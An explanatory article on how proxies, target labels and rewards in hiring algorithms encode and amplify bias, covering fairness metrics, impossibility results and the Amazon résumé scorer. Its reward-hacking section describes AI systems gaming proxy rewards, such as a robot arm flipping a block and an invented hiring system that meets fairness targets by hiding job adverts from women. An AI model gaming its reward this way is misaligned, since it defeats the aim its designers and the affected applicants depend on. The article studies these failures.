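# How reward signals and objectives in hiring systems encode or amplify bias

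## Background: objectives, rewards and proxies in hiring

Employers use software at most stages of recruitment, including to choose who sees a job advert, sort applications before a recruiter reads them, and score candidates for interview. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany in which 94% of respondents used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. Engineers typically build such a tool around an objective function, a quantity that the system maximises or minimises. That quantity has to be countable, such as clicks on an advert or interviews that end in a hire. The stated aim is what the employer or the designers want from the system, or what the law requires of it. This aim, such as hiring good staff or treating men and women equally, is usually harder to count. Bias can enter through differences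 between the objective and the stated aim, even when the objective includes fairness.

### From applicants to a score

Li and colleagues model a hiring decision as an optimisation problem. In each period, a firm sees a set of applicants and a description *X* of each one's education, work history and demographics. *Y* equals 1 if the firm would hire the person after an interview and 0 if it would not. An interview costs *c*, so interviewing an applicant is worth *Y* − *c* to the firm, and passing over the applicant is worth nothing. Since the firm cannot see *Y* in advance, it gives each description a score and interviews the people whose score exceeds *c*. If *c* is 0.1, an applicant with a 30% chance of being hired is worth interviewing and one with a 5% chance is not. The firm then learns how its interviews turned out and can revise the scores.

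Hiring systems arrive at the score in two broad ways. In supervised learning, engineers give the computer past cases, each with a recorded answer, and the computer fits a model that predicts the answer for new cases. The recorded answer, such as "was hired", is called the target label. As far as Li and colleagues could establish, most commercial hiring algorithms work this way.

A reinforcement learning (RL) system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Its rule for choosing actions, called its policy, maps each situation to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. Nobody gives the system the right answers, and the reward carries information only about the action taken. A system that interviews one applicant learns nothing about the applicant it passed over, so it sometimes has to give up some immediate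 reward to try unfamiliar options.

The simplest setting of this kind is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. The system repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option it chose. In a contextual bandit, it also sees a description, such as a résumé, before it chooses. In a Markov decision process, the system's actions also influence the situation it faces next. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses this difference as a rule of thumb for where reinforcement learning proper begins. Screening résumés is a bandit problem if today's interviews have no effect on who applies tomorrow, but it is a Markov decision process if rejected groups stop applying.

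Only the reinforcement learner has a reward in the strict sense. A supervised model's objective is to predict its label with as little error as possible. Because someone then acts on the prediction, a badly chosen label can do much the same damage as a badly chosen reward.

### Proxies, labels and feedback loops

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the aim. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants personable sales staff. Nobody has a good measure of "personable", so the employer uses sales figures instead, and a "good" employee becomes the person with the highest predicted sales.

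Passi and Barocas draw on earlier work by Barocas and Selbst to describe several ways the choice of target can create unfairness. The quality chosen as the target may be unevenly spread across groups. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, in a city where poorer people live further from the centre and have longer journeys to work. The target may also be measured less accurately for one group than for another. This is hard to detect because the test data usually contain the same errors as the training data, which makes the model look accurate. Finally, the target may be harder to predict for some groups, so the model makes more mistakes about them.

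"Was hired" is a label that exists for every applicant, but it is a particularly awkward target because it records a recruiter's judgement. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that an algorithm trained on past hiring decisions takes on whatever bias they contained. Managers' ratings of their staff have the same defect. Job performance is closer to what an employer wants to predict, but *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that nobody can observe it for candidates who were never hired. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds it wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

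A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops by the part of the process that the decision alters. In one of its examples, a hiring algorithm learns about the skills of only the people it selected. In another kind of loop, decisions change who applies. For example, members of a group with low admission rates to a college may be discouraged from applying the next year. Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias.

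### Encoding a bias and amplifying it

A hiring system encodes a bias when it reproduces a disparity already in the data, and amplifies the bias when it makes that disparity larger. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with identical qualifications applied to a firm last year, and recruiters hired 30 of the men and 20 of the women. A model trained on the label "was hired" will estimate a man's chance at 30% and a woman's at 20%, which correctly predicts what the recruiters would do. If the firm now selected applicants at random with those probabilities, it would again hire about 30 men and 20 women, and the system would have encoded the old bias.

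Firms rarely select by lottery, though. They rank applicants and hire from the top of the list. Suppose the résumés differ only in gender, or in a proxy for it. Every man then ranks above every woman, and a firm with 50 places hires 50 men and no women. The gap in hiring rates grows from 10 percentage points to 50, even though the model's predictions haven't changed. Real résumés differ in many other ways, so the effect would normally be weaker, but it runs in the same direction. If the firm then retrains the model on this year's decisions, which include no hired women, the model's estimate of a woman's chance of being hired falls to zero.

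### When raising the proxy lowers the aim

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the gap between proxy and aim as reward hacking, or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned it by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm.

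Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. A policy's return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less, and its expected return, written *J*, is the average over all the ways that chance might fall. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. It is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

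*J*(π) > *J*(π′) under the proxy, while *J*(π) < *J*(π′) under the true reward.

One such reversal is enough to make a proxy hackable. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, which the owner values equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the robot is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, there is no reversal, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen. Small changes in the rooms' true values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because the other two rooms together score higher than the kitchen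 but are worth less.

Unhackable proxies are rare because of how expected return is calculated. It is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. A reward function therefore acts like a direction in the space of possible behaviour, and it ranks policies by how far they lie along that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A system that is free to make small changes of every kind, as it is when it can set the probability of each action, can always make such a change. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any such set of policies, an unhackable proxy either ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two reward functions gives them all the same expected return. The result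 still holds when only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy are considered.

When the system chooses from a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking, given a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added to the original theorem. This applies to an employer choosing among a handful of fixed screening rules, but the employer can know that an unhackable proxy exists without knowing which one it is.

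The strict definition of hackability counts any reversal, however small, whether or not training would ever lead a system to it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly argues that a hackable pair of rewards does not show that the policy a system ends up with is harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that is probably more useful to an employer. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under an existing reference policy, and defines reward hacking as occurring when the policy that is best for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. In hiring, the natural reference policy is what the firm's recruiters were doing before the system was introduced.

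A proxy that tracks the aim at first can stop tracking it once a system optimises hard for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) discusses a model in which resources are limited and the proxy covers only some of the things that matter. Maximising the proxy eventually drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those things could have gone into the proxy. A university department that maximises its publication count, for example, floods journals with variations of the same paper. Neth allows that optimising a proxy may improve matters for a while, but the eventual outcome is worse than the starting point if losing what the proxy omits outweighs any gain on the proxy.

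### An invented example: one aim, three rewards

Suppose an employer wants gender equality in hiring. It has 20 jobs to fill, and 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply. The employer hands recruitment to a learning system and tries three rewards in turn.

Suppose the reward is based on the share of women on a shortlist of 40, with the maximum reward at one half. One policy earns the maximum by shortlisting the 20 strongest men and the 20 women with the weakest applications. Managers interview all 40 and hire 20 men. A second policy shortlists 22 men and 18 women, all on merit, and managers hire 11 men and 9 women. The first policy earns a higher reward, but the employer would prefer the second, which is the reversal in the formal definition.

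The employer then switches to the ratio of selection rates, which is the share of female applicants hired divided by the share of male applicants hired, and gives the highest reward when it equals 1. The system moves the job advert to places where few women will see it. Now 190 men and 10 women apply, and the firm hires 19 men and 1 woman. Both groups have a selection rate of 10%, so the ratio is 1, but women get only one of the 20 jobs. This policy is available only to a system that controls the advertising as well as the selection, so whether a proxy is hackable depends on what the system can do.

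Finally, the employer rewards the system for the share of women among the people it hires, again giving the full score when that share is half. The system earns this score by hiring 10 men into permanent engineering posts and 10 women on six-month contracts at lower pay.

None of these rewards forces the bad outcome. A shortlist of 20 men and 20 women chosen on merit would also have earned the maximum score under the first reward. Since both shortlists earn the same reward, something else determines which one the firm gets, perhaps cost or a second term in the objective that the system learned from the managers' past choices.

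Whether each outcome counts as a failure also depends on what the employer meant. "Gender equality" can mean that the firm treats identical applications identically, that equally qualified men and women have the same chance of a job, that the firm ends up with equal numbers of men and women, or that men and women end up with equal pay and standing. These meanings, some of which researchers have turned into formal fairness metrics, can conflict. With 190 male and 10 female applicants, filling half of the 20 jobs with women means hiring every woman who applied and about one man in nineteen. An employer who cares about equal numbers may accept that, but one who cares about equal chances will not.

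The formal definition of reward hacking compares a proxy with a true reward that is already specified. Here the employer has not yet specified it. Passi and Barocas, who observed a corporate data science team for six months, found that people negotiate the specification of a problem during a project, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. Part of the gap between a hiring system's objective and its aim may therefore exist before anyone trains a model.

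## Fairness metrics and what each can show

Fairness metrics are measures an employer can use to check whether a hiring tool is fair. Researchers have argued about them for some sixty years. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests, and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. The metrics differ in what they compare and in the data they need.

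In an invented example, a firm receives applications from 600 men, 300 of them qualified, and 400 women, 160 of them qualified. Its screening tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 240 | 128 |
| Qualified, rejected | 60 | 32 |
| Unqualified, selected | 30 | 24 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 270 | 216 |
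| All selected | 270 | 152 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified, here 50% for men and 40% for women. For now, we assume that we know which applicants are qualified, including the rejected ones.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a tool to select the same share of each group. A tool that selects 45% of the men and 38% of the women fails this test. The impact ratio expresses the same gap by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For the women, it is 38/45, or 0.84.

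Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The example tool passes this test. Using a tool that fails is not necessarily illegal, because an employer can defend a screen that the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) describes the legal question about any screening device as whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination.

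The four-fifths rule recently lost its official standing at the EEOC. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the agency has approved a final rule withdrawing the guidelines. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026. It adds that employers remain liable under the Civil Rights Act for practices with a disparate impact, meaning those that look neutral but unfairly exclude one group more than another. The impact ratio is still used elsewhere, including in New York City's bias audits.

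An employer can compute selection rates from each applicant's group and the decision alone. Nobody has to judge who was qualified, so the rates are available at once and hard to dispute. But this also means they don't show whether the people selected were qualified, and a lottery among all the applicants would be expected to give a ratio of about 1.00 between two groups' rates. Selection rates also leave out people who never applied, so the system in the earlier example reached a ratio of 1 by placing the advert where few women would see it.

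The ratio is unstable when numbers are small. If 10 men and 10 women apply and the firm picks 5 men and 4 women, the ratio is 0.80 and the firm passes. If it picks one fewer woman, the ratio drops to 0.60 and the firm fails. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) calls the rule simple and intuitive but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use.

### Errors among the qualified and the unqualified

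Equal opportunity requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection whatever their group. This means the groups must have the same false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of qualified people the tool rejects. Equalised odds also requires the groups to have the same false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of unqualified people the tool selects. Here the FNR is 20% and the FPR is 10% for both men and women, so the tool meets both standards. The 7-point gap in selection rates comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

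These metrics need far more data than a selection rate does. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) raise the problem of selective labels in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, where they train a simulated hiring agent on fairness metrics. A real employer would have to guess how many of the 330 rejected men and 248 rejected women were qualified. It could estimate this from past records, but any errors in the estimate would also affect the metric.

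Equalised odds also takes the base rates as given. If fewer women are qualified because earlier employers declined to train them, a tool can pass that disadvantage on and still have identical error rates for men and women.

### What a selection or a score means

Predictive parity requires the share of selected people who turn out to be qualified, called the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same for each group. The example tool fails because 89% of the men it selects are qualified (240 of 270), compared with 84% of the women (128 of 152).

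Positive predictive value (PPV) suits the data an employer has, because it needs outcomes only for people the firm hired. But it ignores everyone else. If the firm randomly discarded half of the women's successful applications, 76 women would remain, 64 of them qualified. The PPV would still be 84%, while the impact ratio would fall to 0.42.

Calibration is a fairness metric for tools that produce a score. Among applicants with a score of 70%, about 70% of the men and 70% of the women should be qualified, and likewise at every other score. A recruiter can then interpret a score the same way for applicants from either group. Checking calibration requires outcomes across the whole range of scores, including low ones, where the firm hires almost nobody.

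A calibrated score can still exclude an entire group. If the tool gave every woman a score of 40%, it would be perfectly calibrated for women, since 40% of them are qualified. But a firm that interviewed only people with scores above 50% would interview no women. Milder versions of this problem probably matter more in practice. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) finds that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, and so are likely to be under-represented among people picked from the top of a list.

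### Individual and counterfactual fairness

All of the metrics so far compare group averages. The example tool could have rejected its 32 qualified women because they used an unusual typeface, and none of the averages would move. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, instead requires a system to treat similar people similarly. In its formal version, somebody first specifies a distance *d* between any two applicants, *x* and *y*, for the purposes of the job. Their chances of selection, *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*), may then differ by no more than that distance:

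|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Under individual fairness, two applicants at a distance of 0.05, a measure of how different they are, could have selection chances of 60% and 65%, but not 60% and 80%. This can be checked without a record of who was qualified, but it requires a way to measure distance, and people disagree about what makes two applicants similar. If the chosen measure treats a career break as a large difference, a tool can turn away most mothers and still comply. Cimpean and colleagues observe that neither individual fairness nor fairness between groups guarantees the other.

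Counterfactual fairness, from a 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues, tests whether a woman would have had the same chance of being hired if she were a man. Changing the name on her résumé is not enough, because being a woman may have affected which degree she took and which jobs she was offered, and those entries might have to change too. As Cimpean and colleagues note, the metric therefore requires causal relationships that are known or accurately simulated, which is much more than an employer's records contain. If the causal model omits a way that gender affects a career, the test misses discrimination that occurs that way. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) treats exact counterfactual fairness as unattainable in practice and sometimes undesirable, and lets the user set how much of the original unfairness to tolerate.

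### Two bad ways to reach parity

The firm in the example can raise its impact ratio from 0.84 to 1.00 without improving its tool. It could select 28 more women at random from the 248 it rejected, raising the women's selection rate to 45%. Or it could remove 42 men at random from the 270 it selected, lowering the men's rate to 38%. The table gives the average result of each method, with men first and women second.

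| | Original tool | 28 women added | 42 men dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 45% / 38% | 45% / 45% | 38% / 38% |
| Impact ratio | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qualified who are selected | 80% / 80% | 80% / 82% | 68% / 80% |
| Unqualified who are selected | 10% / 10% | 10% / 20% | 8% / 10% |
| Selected who are qualified | 89% / 84% | 89% / 73% | 89% / 84% |
| People selected | 422 | 450 | 380 |

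Only about 4 of the 28 extra women are qualified, because the tool had already selected most of the qualified women. An unqualified woman is now twice as likely to be selected as an unqualified man. Dropping the 42 men is levelling down, because about 37 of them are qualified and no woman gains a place.

Parity would even allow the firm to select 180 of the 240 unqualified women and none of the qualified ones, because its impact ratio would still be 1.00. Dwork and colleagues warned that such choices could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Cimpean and colleagues' hiring example, a firm takes on under-qualified women to meet the target, and people later use the women's results to justify hiring more men. Even with the random additions in the table, 27% of the women the firm selected would be unqualified, compared with 11% of the men. A manager who saw those figures in the firm's records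 without knowing how it had made its selections might well draw the wrong conclusion about women.

The objection applies to careless or hostile ways of reaching parity more than to parity itself. If the firm held a second round of interviews and selected 28 of the 32 qualified women the tool had missed, the ratio would also be 1.00, and 87% of the selected women would be qualified. The firm would then fail equal opportunity in the women's favour, because it would have selected 156 of its 160 qualified women (97.5%) but only 80% of its qualified men.

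### Why the metrics conflict

That last result follows from arithmetic. If *p* is a group's base rate, its selection rate is *p* times the chance of selection for a qualified applicant, plus (1 − *p*) times the chance for an unqualified one. Under equalised odds, each chance is the same for men and women, so the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the two chances. In the example, this is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.10), or 7 percentage points. The gap in selection rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or the tool is as likely to select an unqualified applicant as a qualified one.

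Equalised odds and predictive parity also conflict, as researchers found during a dispute over COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives an equation that shows how both claims could be true.

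In hiring terms, take a group of *n* applicants with base rate *p*. The tool correctly selects *n* × *p* × (1 − FNR) qualified people, and wrongly selects *n* × (1 − *p*) × FPR unqualified people. Since PPV is the qualified share of everyone selected, (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong selections divided by the number of correct ones:

(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − *p*) × FPR] / [*p* × (1 − FNR)]

Rearranging this gives Chouldechova's identity:

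FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The one exception is a tool that selects no unqualified people, because both false positive rates are then zero. In the COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a rating with the same positive predictive value for both groups could not also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

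The identity also shows how the tool would have to change for selected women to be as likely to be qualified as selected men. While the tool still selects 80% of qualified women, their false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 6.7%, which means selecting 16 unqualified women instead of 24. This change would violate equalised odds and lower the impact ratio to 0.80, the lowest value that meets the four-fifths rule.

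Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for the qualified members of both groups, and the same average score for the unqualified members. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The example's numbers show why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. If *x* is the average score of the qualified and *y* that of the unqualified, then

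for men, 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5

for women, 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.4

Subtracting one line from the other gives *x* − *y* = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so *x* must be 1 and *y* must be 0, which means every qualified applicant scores 1 and every unqualified applicant scores 0. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies equally to human recruiters.

The conflict disappears when base rates are equal. If 200 of the 400 women were qualified, the same tool would select 180 women, or 45%, and 89% of them would be qualified. Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity would all hold at the same time.

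### How large the conflict is in practice

The impossibility proofs concern exact equality, which few employers would insist on. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) shows that with a small margin of error, many models satisfy equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates and predictive parity together, even when base rates differ moderately. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a model's decisions after training to come as close as possible to satisfying demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, and reports little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that in tests on 18 real datasets, the impossibility results often overstated the practical trade-off.

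The invented firm could follow this advice by having its tool select 19 unqualified women instead of 24. The false positive rate would then be 8% for women and 10% for men, and 87% of the selected women would be qualified, compared with 89% of the selected men. Most people would call those gaps tolerable. However, this compromise between the two metrics would lower the impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.82, moving selection rates slightly further from parity.

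Kleinberg and colleagues had already considered approximate fairness. They proved that their three conditions can nearly hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This is compatible with the more optimistic findings, since much depends on how near is near enough. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put a size on what remains. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is accurate on average across all applicants, they show that

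error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group shares

Error imbalance is a weighted sum of the gaps between groups in the scores of equally qualified people. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps between groups in how often people with the same score are qualified. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side of the equation the total unfairness budget. To apply the equation to yes-or-no decisions, they treat each decision as a score equal to the qualified share of everyone who received it, which in the example is 87% for selection and 16% for rejection. The mean squared error of those scores is 0.124. Men make up 65% of the qualified applicants and 56% of the unqualified, a difference of 0.097. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a budget of about 0.012. Because the tool's error rates are equal for men and women, the whole budget is miscalibration.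 Among selected applicants, 89% of men and 84% of women are qualified, and among rejected applicants, 18% of men and 13% of women are.

A more accurate tool has a smaller budget. One that selected 95% of the qualified and 2% of the unqualified would cut the gap in PPV from five points to one. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in such tasks. When they tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, the methods that improved one metric tended to worsen another. These methods also made predictions less accurate, which enlarged the budget. But their equation leaves out demographic parity, which greater accuracy can worsen. The more accurate tool would have an impact ratio of 0.81, and a perfectly accurate one would have 0.80, the ratio of the base rates. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel in the equation, so a small total doesn't prove that each gap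 is small.

Other recent work changes the assumptions of the proofs. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar in which the scores are calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates. This is sometimes possible because calibration applies to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which the outcome is a quantity, such as a performance rating, and both kinds of fairness hold without perfect prediction.

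Matsui Smola and Smola are more pessimistic about fairness criteria, each of which they treat as a comparison between two groups' averages on some quantity computed from the data. They prove that if the groups' data differ in any way, a tool can meet every criterion on a finite checklist and still violate another that is not on it. Well-chosen criteria shrink the largest difference that can remain but never guarantee that it is zero. Any difference between the groups counts as a potential violation in this theorem, including many that nobody would find unjust. The theorem is therefore better evidence against certifying a tool as fair because it passes a checklist than against using the checklist to look for particular problems.

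### Subgroups hidden by averages

Checking a hiring tool for bias by sex and by age separately can miss unfairness to younger women. Kearns and colleagues made this point in a 2018 paper, which Matsui Smola and Smola cite as showing that an audit of a few subgroups can overlook unfairness to others.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 165 of 300 (55%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 45% |
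| Women | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 45% |
| Both sexes | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The impact ratio can be 1.00 by sex and 1.00 by age even when women under 40 are selected at half the rate of older women. Any group metric can miss a pattern like this.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, more than the firm's 1,000 applicants, so most groups would be too small to yield a meaningful rate. The employer must also have recorded the characteristics. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris and Dennis, 2024) reports that research datasets typically include gender and ethnicity but lack disability, religion and sexual orientation, partly because of data protection law.

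### Who counts as qualified

The example so far assumes that the firm's records correctly identify who is qualified, but the "qualified" label is itself a proxy, with the same weaknesses as any other target label. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) treats this as a question of validity, meaning how well a measurement captures the quality it stands for. Fabris and Dennis find hiring systems that predict qualities ranging from communication skills to commitment, using ratings by experts or online crowd workers, and recordings of mock interviews or YouTube videos. They warn that a misguided fairness evaluation can end up justifying a tool that is unfit for its purpose.

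A biased record can make an unfair tool look fair. Suppose 200 of the 400 women are qualified, the same 50% as among the men, but assessors recorded only 160 of them as qualified. The tool selects 128 of those 160. It treats the other 40 like everyone else recorded as unqualified and selects 4 of them. In total, it selects 132 of the 200 qualified women, or 66%, compared with 80% of the qualified men. An audit that relied on the records would find a selection rate of 80% for both groups and report that the tool satisfies equal opportunity.

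The conflict between the metrics would be partly an artifact of the records in this case, because the true base rates are equal and only the recorded ones differ. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness caused by mismeasured labels. The same is true of any metric that depends on knowing who was qualified. Demographic parity doesn't use records of who was qualified, so it would still show the gap between 45% and 38%. But the selection rates would be the same if the records were right and fewer of the women really were qualified, so the employer would need evidence from outside the tool and its records to tell which was true.

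## Amazon's résumé scorer and the choice of what to predict

Amazon's experimental résumé scorer is probably the best-known example of a biased hiring algorithm. Most public knowledge of it comes from one Reuters story, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (October 2018). The story relies on anonymous sources familiar with the project and includes no code, data or test results that an outsider could check.

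### What Reuters reported

Amazon's specialists began building the programs in 2014, and a team in Edinburgh grew to about a dozen people. They wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One of Dastin's sources said people at Amazon wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the five people to hire.

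Amazon's team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The team trained the models on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

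Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the sources described the results as almost random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Seeing a ranking may still influence a decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports a résumé-screening experiment in which people who saw no AI recommendations chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates, while those who saw biased recommendations followed them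 closely, whichever group the bias favoured. The experiment concerned race rather than gender, and it doesn't show what Amazon's recruiters did.

### How a word acquires a penalty

Dastin's description of the tool fits supervised learning better than reinforcement learning. He doesn't call it reinforcement learning, and nothing in his story suggests that the models received a reward after each recommendation. He also doesn't say which target label the models predicted, so any account of how the bias arose is partly a guess.

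Suppose the scorer was trained to predict whether each applicant was hired. In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 old résumés, 50 of which contain the word "women's". It hired 2 of those 50 applicants (4%) and 95 of the other 950 (10%). Training adjusts the weight on each term to reduce the model's errors in predicting these decisions. If the two groups of résumés are otherwise alike, a model that ignores the word overestimates how often the firm hired people who used it. A negative weight on the word corrects this error, so the model predicts the old decisions more accurately by reproducing the recruiters' preference.

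Under this label, the model penalizes the word only if past applicants with it were hired less often than otherwise similar applicants without it. A shortage of women among the applicants would not be enough. If the firm had hired 5 of the 50 applicants with the word, the same 10% rate as for the others, the word would not help predict hiring and would get no weight, even though 95% of the résumés lack it.

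If the models instead scored candidates by their resemblance to past résumés, "women's" would count against a candidate simply because it was rare. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives an explanation closer to this one in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. She argues that software looking for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the demographics of the existing workforce. Dastin's story attributes the bias to the male majority among past applicants, which is compatible with either mechanism.

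### Correlated features after gender is removed

Deleting gender from the data, along with words such as "women's" that reveal it, may not remove the bias, because many other features of a résumé are correlated with gender. In the earlier example, a firm hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 equally qualified women. Suppose the verb "executed" appears on 60% of the men's résumés and 30% of the women's, and recruiters ignore it.

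| | Men | Women | Hired by the recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Executed" on the résumé | 60 | 30 | 24 of 90 (27%) |
| No "executed" | 40 | 70 | 26 of 110 (24%) |

A model trained without gender data will still learn that the verb predicts being hired, because the verb reflects the recruiters' preference for men. If the firm fills 50 places at random from the 90 people who used the verb, it will hire about 33 men and 17 women. The impact ratio falls from 0.67 under the recruiters to 0.50 under the model.

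Deleting "executed" as well would help only if no other term could serve as a proxy for gender. Using this verb alone, one could guess an applicant's gender correctly 65% of the time. With ten verbs that had the same pattern and appeared independently of one another, the guess would be right about 84% of the time. Amazon's models could draw on about 50,000 terms. An engineer could keep deleting terms until nothing in the résumé predicted gender, but this would probably also remove much of the information the employer wants, such as where people studied and what they did in previous jobs.

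### A measured label swap

Another remedy is to keep the same inputs and change what the model predicts. The clearest measured example comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. At the hospital studied, the software automatically identified patients with risk scores in the top 3% for the extra-care programme. Its stated aim was to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Its inputs did not include race.

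The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995, so an audit that treated cost as the true outcome would have found little wrong. But at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as poverty and to how the health system treats Black patients. A model that predicted cost correctly would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

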